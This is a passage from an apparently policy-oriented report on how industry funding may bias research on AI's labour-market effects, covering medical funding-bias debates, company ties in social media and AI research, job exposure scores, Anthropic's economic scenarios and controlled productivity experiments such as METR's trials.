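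Lisa Bero, who had studied the passive-smoking reviews and later co-wrote the 2017 Cochrane review, wanted to add funding to the form as an item. Bero argued that funding fits the definition of a bias, that evidence links it to results, and that the existing items do not capture it. Bero also argued that the new item could overlap with the others, because the form doesn't require the risks to be mutually exclusive, and that it would be useful when companies had paid for every available study and reviewers had nothing to compare them with. Bero thought opponents were assuming that reviewers could identify every mechanism of bias and measure it perfectly.

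Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, replied that funding is a proxy for faults that reviewers should look for directly. Skilled professionals usually run companies' trials and follow detailed procedures, and there is little evidence that they use worse methods or commit fraud more often. The problems come mainly from outcomes and whole studies that companies don't report, and from the treatment they choose for comparison.

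Sterne's main example was Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. In a Merck-funded trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcer complications than patients on an older drug, naproxen, but about five times the risk of a heart attack. The article suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. Eleven of the 13 principal authors had financial ties to Merck, and the other two worked there. By the time Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial showed the danger, an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

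A mark against the trial's funding might have made doctors suspicious, but they still would not have known what to suspect. The heart-attack figures were in the article, "staring the scientific community in the face", as Sterne put it. The problem lay in the comparison and the explanation. Sterne also argued that an analysis pooling the published trials of the flu drug Tamiflu was biased, though the trials themselves were not necessarily so, because it almost certainly left out negative ones. Sterne still wanted every review to display conflicts of interest, and thought company funding was a good reason to search harder for missing studies.

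Cochrane's form has stayed closer to Sterne's position. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists the revised version's five categories, and funding is not one of them, though one covers selection of the reported result. But since 2012 Cochrane has separately required its reviews to say who funded the trials they include. The share that did so rose from 30% in 2010 to 84% in 2016–2018, according to *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses of drug trials*. Among reviews published elsewhere, it was 15%. *AMSTAR 2*, a checklist for judging the quality of reviews, now includes a question about whether the reviewers reported who funded the trials.

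GRADE, a system many medical guideline writers use, also has no separate penalty for funding. It rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons: risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates and publication bias. Company funding matters mainly as a possible sign of publication bias. Reviewers should suspect that studies are missing when the evidence consists of several small trials and companies paid for most of them.

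Sterne's approach is more informative when reviewers can check a study for faults. In medicine they can often consult a trial's registered plan or the regulator's files. Someone reading a developer's study of its own AI system usually has neither. Bero's argument is stronger for such studies, because the developer's role may be the only visible sign that something could be missing.

### Company ties in social media research

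Researchers have measured how many technology studies have company ties, how much attention those studies get and which topics they cover. Nobody has produced a count like Cochrane's for technology research.

For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for links between the articles' 1,210 authors and four companies that own social media platforms: Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. An article had a "disclosable tie" if any author had worked for one of the companies, taken its money or collaborated with its staff within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

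By that standard, 49% of the articles had a tie, but only 20% showed one anywhere in the text, including in the authors' job titles. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. A legislative aide relying on the declarations would have mistaken many company-linked studies for independent ones.

The ties were concentrated among a few prominent researchers. Only 21% of authors had any, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Researchers with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie. An editor with a recent tie handled 35% of the articles that had an academic editor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimated the ties of anonymous reviewers, and conclude that only about one article in five had no link to the companies through its authors, editors or reviewers.

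Articles with company ties drew about twice as much attention as those without, and policy documents cited them more often. The cause is unclear. Companies may have promoted the articles, access to company data may have made them more interesting, or companies may have chosen to work with researchers who were already well known. Whatever the reason, policymakers are more likely to come across company-linked work than its share of the literature would suggest.

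The topics also differed. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms spread content. This pattern could have arisen because companies preferred to fund studies of users' behaviour over studies of their products' design, or because researchers interested in users needed company data more.

The study measured the opportunity for bias rather than bias itself, because it did not test whether articles with ties reached conclusions that favoured the companies. Its definition of a tie is also broad enough that one article written with a Microsoft researcher would count as a tie in a later study of Facebook. On the other hand, public records miss much of the funding that companies provide. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that only 14% of the editors' years of company funding appeared in public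 sources. Outsiders can't easily check the count, because the researchers did not release their dataset, which would identify individuals. The researchers also disclosed some links of their own, including a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 on which one of them was senior personnel.

Ride-hailing provides more direct evidence that sponsored research influences policy. Conlow reports in ProMarket that Uber paid academic economists hundreds of thousands of dollars for research that supported its case against regulation, and that this research contributed to policymakers' decisions to reject rules Uber opposed. Researchers are also attracted by access to data, which the economist Luigi Zingales, cited by Conlow, has said "can make a researcher's career" when the dataset is private. Conlow notes that studies based on such data often suit the company that supplied it. An economist who hopes to use an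 AI developer's usage records again faces the same temptation to produce findings that favor the developer.

### What companies fund and publish in AI

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, using the papers' acknowledgements to identify funders. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and free computing power or access to models may not count as funding.

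Other researchers cited company-funded papers much more often. Between 2018 and 2022, the median company-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups, respectively. This comparison is less reliable because it uses each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. An h-index normally grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation favours the smallest group, the company-funded papers.

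The title's claim of "greater insularity" also calls for caution. Company-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, but papers with public funding and papers with no funding favoured their own groups even more strongly. The groups' citations were also similarly concentrated by field. Company-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% and 72% for the other groups. The study shows that company-funded research is prominent but offers little evidence that it is insular. It also provides almost no evidence about research on AI's effects on workers, because it covers technical papers up to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

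In an earlier analysis cited by Gnewuch and Ruas, 59% of top-journal papers on AI's ethical and social implications had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, asked whether developers study what happens after they release a system. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated from January 2020 to March 2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They searched the titles and abstracts for words associated with high-risk uses and effects, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "persuasive". Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched, so both groups had largely neglected these topics.

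The breakdown by topic is more informative than the totals. The rates below are each group's number of papers on a topic divided by its total number of papers.

| Topic, from counts by Strauss and colleagues | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Medical settings | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 4 | 4 |
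| Factual and coding errors | 8 | 16 |

Companies wrote about factual and coding errors at twice the rate of universities, and about misinformation at a third of their rate. Errors annoy paying customers, which gives developers a commercial reason to study them and publicise their progress, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. This pattern suggests that commercial interest may guide the choice of topic, but the numbers are small, and the companies' rate for misinformation is based on eight papers.

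The study has other weaknesses. A keyword search can miss relevant papers that use different words. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, although those sometimes discuss persuasion and misuse. They used OpenAI's models to sort safety papers by type, even though OpenAI was one of the developers they were studying. They also work for a project that campaigns for more disclosure, so they have a stake in finding gaps. Their search terms didn't cover productivity or job losses, on which developers have since published a great deal.

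### Whether the medical figures apply to AI

The medical studies are good evidence that AI developers' research will tend to favour developers, but they don't provide a sound estimate of how much. Cochrane's figure of 1.27 can't be a constant, because if 90% of independent studies found that a tool saved time, multiplying by 1.27 would imply that 114% of developers' studies did.

Cochrane's reviewers could pool results because drug trials are alike. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most name their funder and that trials of the same type of drug often measure similar outcomes. AI studies range from measurements of minutes saved to forecasts of unemployment in 2030. It is often unclear which results favour the developer, and some kinds of evidence, such as usage records, have no independent group to compare with. A study like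 Turner's is also impossible, because no agency holds a complete list of the experiments AI developers have run.

The bias could be larger in AI research than in drug trials. Drug companies' trials follow set procedures and measure outcomes in patients, whereas a forecast of AI's effect on jobs depends on assumptions that the forecaster chooses. The nearest medical equivalent is the cost-effectiveness study, which uses a model to estimate whether a drug is worth its price. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed such studies for cholesterol-lowering drugs and found that every company-sponsored study reached a favourable conclusion about the sponsor's drug, a more worrying record than that of drug trials.

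The bias could be smaller for some claims. Anyone with a modest budget can buy access to a released AI model and repeat a published test of its abilities, while few people can afford to repeat a drug trial. A developer that exaggerates a test score therefore risks being caught quickly. The risk is much lower for claims about how millions of customers use its product or how an unreleased model behaves.

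The ways bias arises in other fields apply to AI better than the numbers from those fields do. An AI developer can choose a convenient comparison as easily as Merck could. A trial that compares a chatbot with no software will probably show a bigger saving than one that compares it with the search engine and templates staff already have. An agency deciding whether to buy the chatbot needs the figure from the second trial.

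## Job exposure scores, task tests and economic forecasts

Much of the developer evidence on jobs does not come from trials. Claims that AI "exposes" a certain share of jobs are usually based on exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that an AI system could do or speed up. Economists also use these scores to forecast growth and unemployment, so how someone rated tasks in 2023 can affect a prediction about 2030.

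### How researchers build an exposure score

Researchers start with O*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists the tasks in about 900 occupations. People or an AI model then rate each task against a written rule. Under the most widely used rule, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a task is exposed if a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. The task is directly exposed if the model alone could save that much time, and indirectly exposed if someone would first have to build extra software around the model. Researchers average the ratings to get a score for the occupation, often giving indirectly exposed tasks half credit. They then add up the workers in every occupation that scores above a chosen threshold.

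A hypothetical benefits caseworker has ten tasks. Raters decide that a language model alone could halve the time for two of them, drafting letters and summarising case notes. For five more, such as checking an applicant's income against tax records, the model would need extra software to halve the time. The other three, including home visits, are not exposed. If each of the five counts as half a task, the exposure score is (2 + 2.5) ÷ 10, or 45%.

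| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Caseworker's score | Counted if the threshold is 10%? | Counted if the threshold is 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | Yes | No |
| Half | 45% | Yes | No |
| Full | 70% | Yes | Yes |

If 300,000 people did this job, an estimate of how many workers have at least half their tasks exposed would include all of them or none. The way tasks are weighted can also move a job across that threshold. Eloundou and colleagues count an occupation's core tasks twice. If the caseworker's core tasks are the two directly exposed ones and two of the five that need software, the score with half credit rises from 45% to 54%. The ratings of the individual tasks stay the same.

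National figures are just as sensitive. Eloundou and colleagues estimate that 19% of US workers have at least half their tasks exposed, counting each task that needs extra software as half a task. The figure falls to 3% if those tasks don't count and rises to 49% if they count fully. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) made the same comparison using the 2023 ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4. The number of workers in occupations more than half exposed ranged from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, depending on how much those tasks counted. They call this weighting a choice "that no data can settle", because it depends on how much software that hasn't been built should count today.

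### From an OpenAI paper to Senate proposals

*GPTs are GPTs* has four authors, three affiliated with OpenAI and one with the University of Pennsylvania. Its best-known finding is that about 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed. That threshold is low enough to include the caseworker however the tasks are scored. The paper does not predict when employers will adopt AI, and its measure does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. The paper also warns that its raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations.

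People have not always repeated these warnings when citing the estimates. According to Cohere's *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), the International Monetary Fund, the European Parliament and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have cited the estimates, and US Senate proposals have referred to them. In *AI Exposure Scores*, the fuller report behind that summary, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue that officials are using the scores to answer questions they were not designed for. The scores estimate which tasks in American jobs a model from early 2023 could speed up, but officials want to know which workers will need protection, often in other countries and always with newer AI.

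Cohere is an AI developer and competes with OpenAI, so it has some interest in criticising a rival's most famous paper. But most of its criticisms repeat limits that Eloundou and colleagues stated in 2023, and anyone can check them against the original. Figures can also easily change when they are summarised. Lund and colleagues report that the best models' score on an index of AI abilities has risen by about 26% since GPT-4, but Cohere's own summary describes this as a gap of roughly 26 percentage points, even though the index is not a percentage.

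### When AI models rate AI's abilities

TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* reviews 28 of the publications that news and opinion articles cite most often on the subject. It counts 13 that find AI is causing or will cause large job losses, 13 that find the effect unclear, and two that predict new jobs will make up for any losses. More than half of the 13 that find large losses used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do, and some used the same model whose abilities they were assessing.

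TechEquity campaigns on behalf of workers, and it calls the idea that AI is unstoppable a convenient story for companies deciding whom to lay off. Its conclusion that the most rigorous studies are also the most uncertain suits that position and depends on its own judgement of which studies are rigorous. It also describes exposure in terms of whether AI could match an expert, whereas *GPTs are GPTs* bases it on time saved.

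Independent work supports the complaint about AI raters. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three recent models the 2023 rule and the same tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. When the researchers used the scores to estimate effects on US counties, changing the model turned a statistically significant negative effect into an insignificant positive one.

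This shows that models are inconsistent judges, but not that they overstate what they can do. In *GPTs are GPTs*, human raters and GPT-4 both found that about 14% of the tasks in an average occupation were directly exposed. When tasks that required extra software were counted as half, the averages were 30% for the human raters and 34% for GPT-4. That agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the human raters were the paper's authors and contractors who had reviewed OpenAI's models for the company. On individual tasks, the human raters and GPT-4 chose the same rating only about two-thirds of the time.

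An occupation's exposure score can change greatly when researchers change the method. Mouchel and colleagues combined ratings from seven models, gave the models news and research to consult, and adjusted the results towards records of how people use Claude. Court reporters' exposure fell from 96% to 21%, while market research analysts' rose from 50% to 89%. Legislators should be wary of any retraining programme whose occupations were chosen from a single set of scores.

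### Tests on real work

Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by giving a model real work to do. For GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The first results OpenAI published ranked a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, highest. The professionals rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of comparisons. OpenAI has since reported much higher scores for newer models.

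Blind grading makes GDPval better evidence of ability than a rater's opinion of a task description. But each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model had a single attempt in the original test. Much professional work consists of finding out what a client needs, obtaining missing information and revising a draft after criticism. An average score also gives little indication of how serious the failures would be.

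Results depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose and how they define success. In the Remote Labor Index, another 2025 test based on real professional work, AI agents completed only 2.5% of tasks acceptably when the test was first published, according to Lund and colleagues. Models have improved greatly since then, so neither of these early results describes what AI can do now. But a committee that heard only one of them in 2025 would have formed a very different view depending on which one it heard.

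### Anthropic's measure of observed exposure

People may not use AI even for tasks it can do well. In March 2026 Anthropic published observed exposure, a measure by its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory that counts only tasks people already do with Claude. To count, a task must score at least a half in *GPTs are GPTs* and appear at least 100 times in the company's sample of work-related use. Fully automated tasks get full credit, and tasks in which Claude assists a person get half. The economists then average the results, giving more weight to tasks that take more time.

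Suppose people often use Claude for three of the caseworker's seven exposed tasks, automating one and getting help with two. If all ten tasks take equal time, observed exposure is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 10, or 20%.

In computing and mathematical occupations, Anthropic puts theoretical exposure at 94% and observed exposure at 33%. It predicts that use will grow to close the gap as AI improves and spreads. That prediction would please investors, but the data do not establish it, because some of the gap may be permanent. For example, the 2023 raters judged that AI could speed up authorising drug refills, yet Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for it. Laws or the need for human checks may keep people from using Claude for some such tasks, however good the model becomes.

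Observed exposure also depends partly on the older scores, despite its name. A task counts as zero if the 2023 ratings said AI could not help with it, however often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) therefore argues that such a measure cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption. And Claude's users are not typical of all workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that switching the platform that supplied the usage data changed the estimated effect on employment by a factor of 1.9. Data from one company's consumer and business products gave effects in opposite directions.

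Anthropic used the measure to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among the 30% who had no observed exposure. It found no systematic increase for the exposed group since late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The method could have detected a difference of about one percentage point, so a smaller effect remains possible. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations fell by about 14%, but this result was barely statistically significant. TechInformed reported that Anthropic corrected the chart of this finding because its labels were reversed.

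To illustrate what the method could detect, Anthropic described a hypothetical "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the most exposed group doubles from 3% to 6%. Fortune magazine called such a recession "absolutely possible" in its headline on the study (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*), without mentioning there that the study had found no rise in unemployment.

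### The assumptions behind Anthropic's economic scenarios

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios for 2030, which differ mainly because the economists chose different inputs.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Assumed use of AI where it can help | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Assumed productivity gain when people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
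| Assumed share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Assumed new human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Resulting GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Resulting unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

A reader can nearly reproduce the model's productivity results by hand. In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 50% × 60%, or 30%, of all tasks. The model uses a logarithmic gain of 0.8 on each task and assumes that workers receive 60% of national income. Multiplying 0.30 by 0.8 and 0.6 gives 14%, close to the full model's 13% rise in productivity. The model is useful for working out what a set of assumptions implies, but it can't show which assumptions are right.

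The economists took the scenarios' range for how many tasks AI will be able to affect by 2030 from the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, and the starting point for 2026 from observed exposure. Exposure scores, observed exposure and the scenarios all depend partly on the same 2023 ratings, so a committee that hears about all three might overestimate how much independent evidence it has.

The unemployment figures also depend on how quickly wages adjust, and Korinek and colleagues say there is no agreed value for that speed. In their main version of the extreme scenario, 17.9% of cognitive workers (those in management, professional, sales and office jobs) are unemployed. If wages adjusted immediately, only 2.6% would be unemployed, but cognitive wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, unemployment among these workers would reach 24%. The harm to workers is large in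 every version, but reporting only the unemployment rate could make it look enormous or negligible.

The model leaves out some ways things could get worse. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model does not account for unemployed workers spending less, which could cause further job losses. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Korinek and colleagues disclose both omissions.

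They also surveyed 10,980 US adults and report that the typical respondent's expectations match the substantial scenario. The two match partly because the economists used that scenario's values for inputs the survey did not cover. The survey measures what the public expects, which may be a poor guide to what AI will do.

### Amodei's warnings and McCrory's data

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said in his May 2025 warning about entry-level white-collar jobs that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. In July 2026 McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", at least not yet. Lichtenberg (2026) presents the second statement as a rebuttal of the first in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

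The two statements mostly cover different periods. McCrory described the labour market up to mid-2026, when unemployment was 4.2%, while Amodei's warning runs until May 2030. The absence of an effect so far should still make a reader somewhat more doubtful of the warning. Suppose the chance of seeing no effect by mid-2026 was 70% if Amodei is right and 95% if he is wrong. A reader who had thought the warning 50% likely to come true should then lower that estimate to about 42%.

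McCrory's and Amodei's forecasts come closer to conflicting over the near future. McCrory also wrote that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. If that is correct, the surge Amodei described would have to arrive in less than three years, between mid-2027 and May 2030. Anthropic's scenarios allow for such a late rise, since they hardly diverge before the end of 2027. But even the extreme scenario reaches only 11.9% unemployment by the start of 2030, near the bottom of Amodei's range. Anyone who quotes 20% to a legislature is therefore going well beyond the most disruptive case the company's own economists modelled.

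The two men also explain AI's effect on work differently. Amodei has called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". McCrory says its abilities are uneven and that there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task. In May 2026 Amodei suggested that workers whose jobs were 90% automated might become far more productive at the remaining 10%, but a month later he again warned of lasting job losses.

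Independent evidence, including the Yale Budget Lab's, broadly supports McCrory's description of the present, except possibly for young workers. Stanford economists using payroll records found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%, a result Anthropic cites alongside its own. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* notes that the Stanford researchers do not claim to have proved AI was responsible, and now think wider economic conditions probably explain the declines before 2024. Such an effect might not show up in unemployment figures, because young people who can't find a first job may stay in education or stop looking.

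### Using scores to decide where to look

Exposure scores are more reliable for ranking occupations than for counting threatened workers. Mouchel and colleagues' ranking closely matched the 2023 ranking, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation fell to 0.54 when they counted only direct exposure, so a state should check whether an occupation still ranks high under several scoring methods. Lund and colleagues cite research in which combined scores predicted unemployment risk much better than any single score.

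A state labour department could use such a list to decide which occupations to survey first, or where to watch for falling recruitment. It would need other information to decide who should get help. Lund and colleagues also cite evidence that workers in highly exposed occupations tend to have more savings and transferable skills than other workers, so the most exposed workers are not always the most vulnerable. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes Korinek, who expects the next year or two to show how fast AI is improving and spreading. A legislature could decide now what fall in hiring or rise in unemployment would trigger extra support, without choosing a scenario.

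A legislature cannot work out from exposure scores how many jobs will be lost. If the caseworker's two directly exposed tasks take eight hours of a 40-hour week, halving that time frees four hours. The caseworker's exposure score would be the same whether an agency with a backlog used those hours to process more claims or an agency facing a budget cut eliminated one post in ten.

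## Controlled experiments on productivity and skill

Experiments can directly measure how much time AI saves, whereas exposure scores depend on guesses about how much it could save. Most of the best-known experiments involve programmers, whose work leaves a timed record. AI developers ran some of them and independent researchers ran others, and the two groups made very different choices about whom to test, what tasks to use, and how to score the results.

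### The GitHub Copilot experiment

GitHub, a Microsoft company, sells a coding assistant called Copilot. In May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release, researchers from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT hired 95 programmers through Upwork to test it. They randomly chose 45 of them to have access to Copilot and asked all 95 to write a simple web server (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*). Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

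Random assignment makes this good evidence that Copilot sped up the task, but the task suited Copilot. The instructions called the program a "toy", and it did not have to handle real network traffic. Participants wrote new code instead of changing someone else's, and they could see the 12 automatic tests the program had to pass. They earned more for working faster, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Peng and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code. They also compared only the 35 people in each group who finished, which left out about a quarter of the participants.

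Small programs like this one are a minor part of most programmers' work. If someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week on such tasks, cutting that time by 55.8% saves a little over two hours, or less than 6% of the week. Peng and colleagues cautioned that benefits may vary across tasks, but noted that a 55.8% gain across all American computer workers would have a notable impact on economic growth. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) cited the result in support of a "large and growing benefit" from Copilot. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI-assisted programming in *Vibe Coding* and found that this was the most often repeated productivity figure in their collection.

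### Experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and Google

Field experiments avoid artificial tasks by studying people in their normal jobs. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three such experiments at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 manufacturer. Each company gave Copilot to a random subset of its programmers before the rest. Across 4,867 people, using Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the estimate, was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Cui, Demirer and colleagues warn in the published abstract that each experiment was noisy on its own and that results varied between them.

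According to MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works, the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analysed the data. Two of the six authors are at Microsoft. Much of the work is open to scrutiny. In an appendix, for example, Cui and colleagues explain that Microsoft's sample shrank from 1,746 people to 1,521 mainly because they removed staff who were not software developers. But readers cannot tell whether any of the companies ran a similar experiment and withheld the result.

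The choice of outcome is a bigger problem. The researchers counted pull requests, bundles of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. A programmer who splits the same work into two smaller bundles doubles the count without producing more.

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues at Google (2024) timed 96 of the company's engineers as they added a logging service to ten files of unfamiliar code. The researchers had started from the Copilot experiment's task and looked for one closer to everyday work at Google. In the experiment, run in summer 2024, half of the engineers had three AI features switched on. They took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those without AI, a saving of 16%. The difference was statistically significant in a test on the logarithm of the times (p = 0.038).

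Google's headline figure of about 21% comes from a different calculation that adjusts for participants' seniority and coding habits. Its confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it is not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The paper's abstract gives this figure alongside the claim that AI "significantly shortened" the task, but only the unadjusted comparison was statistically significant. Google's tools probably saved some time on this task, but 96 people were too few to show how much.

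Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not "fully eliminate the risk" of evaluating their own team's tools. Outsiders had no access to the tools, and Google's intellectual property made it hard to hire a contractor. They conclude that the findings support continued investment in the features they tested.

Although AI developers ran both studies, Google's estimate is well under half the Copilot study's. Google's harder task may explain part of the gap, but the tools and participants also differed. Paradis and colleagues think the difference in participants matters most, because Google's engineers were a more uniform group than the Upwork freelancers in the Copilot study.

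### METR's trial and the gap between felt and measured speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. Because the tasks were fixed beforehand, nobody could raise their measured output by splitting work into smaller pieces. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour, with no bonus for speed.

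In a METR trial covering 246 tasks averaging two hours each, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists to whom METR described the study had predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts a 38% cut. Participants were free to ignore the AI tools on any task, so the slowdown suggests that they often misjudged when the tools would help.

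The Copilot participants, by contrast, underestimated how much the tool had helped them, guessing that it had saved them 35% when the measured saving was 55.8%. Programmers who had worked without Copilot and had only watched a one-minute video about it also guessed 35% on average. In METR's trial, too, the estimates barely changed after weeks of experience. When people are asked how much time AI saved them, they may largely report what they expected it to save, which is a reason to be wary of surveys like Pennsylvania's.

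Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) found a similar split in the wider literature on coding assistants. In the studies they reviewed for *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, opinion-based results were largely positive, while objective and statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative ones.

METR's participants also supplied the measured times themselves, by logging how long they spent on each task. But these logs are less prone to error than a single impression at the end, and the researchers could compare them with screen recordings.

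The trial included only 16 people, who knew their projects intimately and so had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would. Only 44% had used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five and against six. They stress that the result does not rule out AI being useful in other settings, or later models helping in this one.

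METR had no coding tool to sell, but it has ties to the AI industry. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR has contributed to system cards for OpenAI and Anthropic, as the software blogger Simon Willison notes.

### Programmers who will not work without AI

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). For ten programmers who returned from the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out a slight slowdown. By these estimates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take a returning programmer 82 minutes with it, compared with 119 in early 2025.

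Several secondary accounts have misreported this. METR's phrase, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to confuse with the earlier slowdown of 19%. Michels and colleagues write that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", and their table lists −18% for the new experiment and −19% for the old one, as if both were slowdowns. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns of the opposite mistake, found in posts that present the 18% as an established productivity gain.

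METR itself considers the data unreliable, because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. A growing share refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

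An experiment can miss most of AI's real effect if participants hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, saving 25% of the total time. If the programmer submits the five tasks that AI doesn't help with and only one of the others, the experiment covers 12 hours of work and finds a saving of one hour, or about 8%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks submitted.

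Other problems arose after random assignment. Some participants were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and struggled to say how long each task had taken.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true speedup, but calls the data "very weak evidence" of the speedup's size. It published the dataset, so outsiders could test how much the missing tasks might matter. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% for the whole sample and 12% for tasks on which programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half of all tasks and programmers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains. TFD chose these assumptions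 to favour a large speedup and does not offer 20% as a best guess.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or a return to set tasks. Set tasks would make it easier to keep people in the study, but would lose the realism that distinguished METR's first trial from the Copilot trial.

Independent researchers will find it harder than AI developers to run experiments without asking anyone to give up AI. A developer can withhold a new feature from randomly chosen customers, but this shows only how much better the new version is than the old one. In occupations where few people use AI yet, a government can still measure AI's full effect. A state that plans to give its caseworkers an AI tool should run the experiment before they come to depend on it.

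### What the studies show together

The experiments differ in who ran them and who chose the tasks, and the measured effects tend to be smaller on real tasks than on set exercises.

| Experiment | Who ran it | Who chose the tasks | Result with AI (95% interval) |
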